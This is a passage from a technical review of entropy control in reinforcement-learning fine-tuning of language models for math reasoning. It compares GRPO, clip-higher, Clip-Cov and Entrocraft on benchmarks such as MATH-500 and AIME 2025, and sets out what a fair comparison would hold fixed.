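| IF-Eval | 80.5 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 66.2 | 69.1 |

With four updates per round, ordinary GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model on MATH500, AMC 2023 and Minerva Math. Clip-Cov avoided all three losses and clip-higher avoided two, which is good evidence that the fixes preserve coverage on problems like the training set. They didn't preserve instruction following, where clip-higher scored lowest of the five. The large gains on AIME 2025 are probably overstated, because Jin and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which checkpoint to evaluate.

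Higher pass@64 doesn't show that a model has learned to solve something new. If the untrained model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, its chance of solving it within 64 attempts is 6%. If training raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance becomes 96%. The problem looks newly solved at 64 attempts, but the untrained model would have had a 63% chance of solving it within 1,000. A softmax gives every possible response some probability, so whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets.

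The disagreement over whether training produces new abilities is partly about how many attempts each model gets. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* found that base models overtake trained ones when both get enough attempts. Park and colleagues cite it among papers suggesting that training only reweights existing reasoning, but they also cite several that report abilities absent from the base model. One of these, *ProRL*, used clip-higher and a KL penalty to keep entropy stable over long training. Park and colleagues' own pass@32 results support the view that preserving entropy limits the loss, but 32 attempts are too few to show that a trained model has gone beyond its base model.

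### When lower entropy helps

Two papers from 2025 report that language models improved when trained to lower their entropy, which suggests that higher entropy is not good in itself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, by Agarwal and colleagues, and *One-Shot Entropy Minimization*, by Gao and colleagues, made low entropy the training objective. Chen and colleagues note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that both report substantial gains without using any checked answers.

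An example with two possible answers shows how this can work and when it should fail. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 60% of the time. Squaring both probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 sharpens the distribution and raises the correct answer's probability to 69%. If the correct answer starts at 40%, the same operation lowers it to 31%. Entropy is the same in both cases, before and after sharpening, because it doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

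Chen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model and the problems. They trained with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Researchers dispute whether such rewards can improve a model at all. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a clip, entropy rose and accuracy on MATH500 often improved. With a clip, entropy fell, and accuracy could improve or decline.

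Chen and colleagues then replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions. Over 20 passes through the data, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little improvement. On the same problems, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, both stronger reasoning models, improved steadily in the early passes. They attribute the difference to which responses each model already favored. A strong model concentrates its probability on correct responses, whereas a weaker one can become confident in wrong ones.

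Random rewards help separate the effects of entropy from those of learning, but they also make these runs a limited guide to ordinary training. A real reward pushes the model away from a confident wrong answer whenever at least one sample in the group is correct. The model is most likely to stay stuck on a wrong answer when every sample is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems and after entropy has collapsed. Preserving entropy should therefore matter most on problems the model rarely solves.

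### Training to a planned entropy curve

Most fixes let entropy go wherever training takes it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, treat it as something to schedule, like a learning rate. Their method, Entrocraft, sets a target range and filters the responses to each problem before the update:

- If entropy is below the range, discard the responses with positive advantages.
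- If entropy is above the range, discard the responses with negative advantages.
- If entropy is within the range, keep them all.

When Jin and colleagues trained on only one sign of the advantage, positive advantages lowered entropy and negative ones raised it. The filter relies on the same effect. Because it changes which responses contribute to the gradient, it can bring entropy to a new target within a few steps.

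Li and colleagues compared three schedules for the entropy target on Qwen3-4B-Base, using a dataset of about 440,000 mathematics problems. One schedule held the target at 0.5. The other two lowered the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2, one linearly and the other along a cosine curve. With the fixed target, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples and accuracy dropped. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of wrong responses late in training, which left very few examples for the updates that raise entropy. With both decreasing schedules, training stayed stable and the model kept improving, and the linear one did slightly better.

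They also compared Entrocraft with clip-higher and Clip-Cov over the long run. The scores are mean@32, in percent, after 100,000 and 400,000 training samples.

| Method | MATH-500, 100K | MATH-500, 400K | AIME 2025, 100K | AIME 2025, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.2 | 76.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Clip-higher | 76.0 | 78.8 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 76.5 | 77.5 | 10.9 | 15.0 |
| Entrocraft | 76.9 | 79.9 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

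This comparison offers some of the best support for the claim that exploration leads to a better final model. After 100,000 samples, clip-higher was no better than GRPO on AIME 2025. By 400,000 samples, it was 4.2 points ahead because it had kept improving while GRPO had not. Both mean accuracy and coverage rose. If this pattern is general, many published comparisons may have ended too early to show the main benefit of preserving entropy.

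The advantage of precise control over simpler fixes is less certain. Li and colleagues state that Entrocraft leads at every stage, but after 300,000 samples Clip-Cov was 0.4 points ahead on MATH-500. They also report a 50% increase in pass@32 on AIME 2025, but in their main results table the AIME score rises from 40.0% with GRPO to 46.7% with Entrocraft, a relative gain of 17%, or two problems out of 30. Adding Entrocraft raised average mean@32 by about 6 points with GRPO but by 2.4 points with GSPO.

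Entrocraft also changes more than entropy. It discards some correct responses, so the model trains on a different mix of successes and failures, and sometimes on fewer responses. A control that discarded the same number of responses at random would help separate these effects from the effect of entropy. The best schedule ended with an entropy of only 0.1 to 0.2, so the result supports lowering entropy slowly rather than keeping it high.

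### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare models with the same starting weights, training problems, updates per round and number of responses contributing to the gradient, and would tune each method equally. It would bring the models to the same entropy by several unrelated methods, such as a higher upper clipping limit, an entropy bonus and a filter on responses, and train them well past the point where ordinary GRPO levels off. If the resulting models differed as much as the four in the earlier table, entropy couldn't be the main cause of their accuracy.

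Comparisons also need to account for sampling temperature. Jin et al. and Park et al. evaluated their models at a temperature of 1, while Li et al. used 0.6. A high temperature lowers a high-entropy model's accuracy, while a low one can hide the coverage it has preserved. Testing every model at several temperatures would show each model's best mean@k and best pass@k. It would also show whether raising the temperature of a collapsed model restores the lost solutions. If it did, preserving entropy during training would be less useful at test time, though it could still help the model learn.

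Measuring small differences between methods reliably takes many runs, and therefore a lot of compute. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, average pass@32 varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a 5-point gain takes about six runs per setting, and a 2-point gain takes nearly 30. They estimate that one run used 240 GPU-hours, so testing for a 2-point difference between two settings would take about 14,000 GPU-hours. Most of the comparisons between fixes involve gains of a few points and one run per method.

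Researchers should not use the test problems to choose checkpoints, and they should read a sample of the correct solutions to check for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find a given answer within 64 attempts 6% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. At large $k$, a model that guesses more widely can score higher without reasoning any better.
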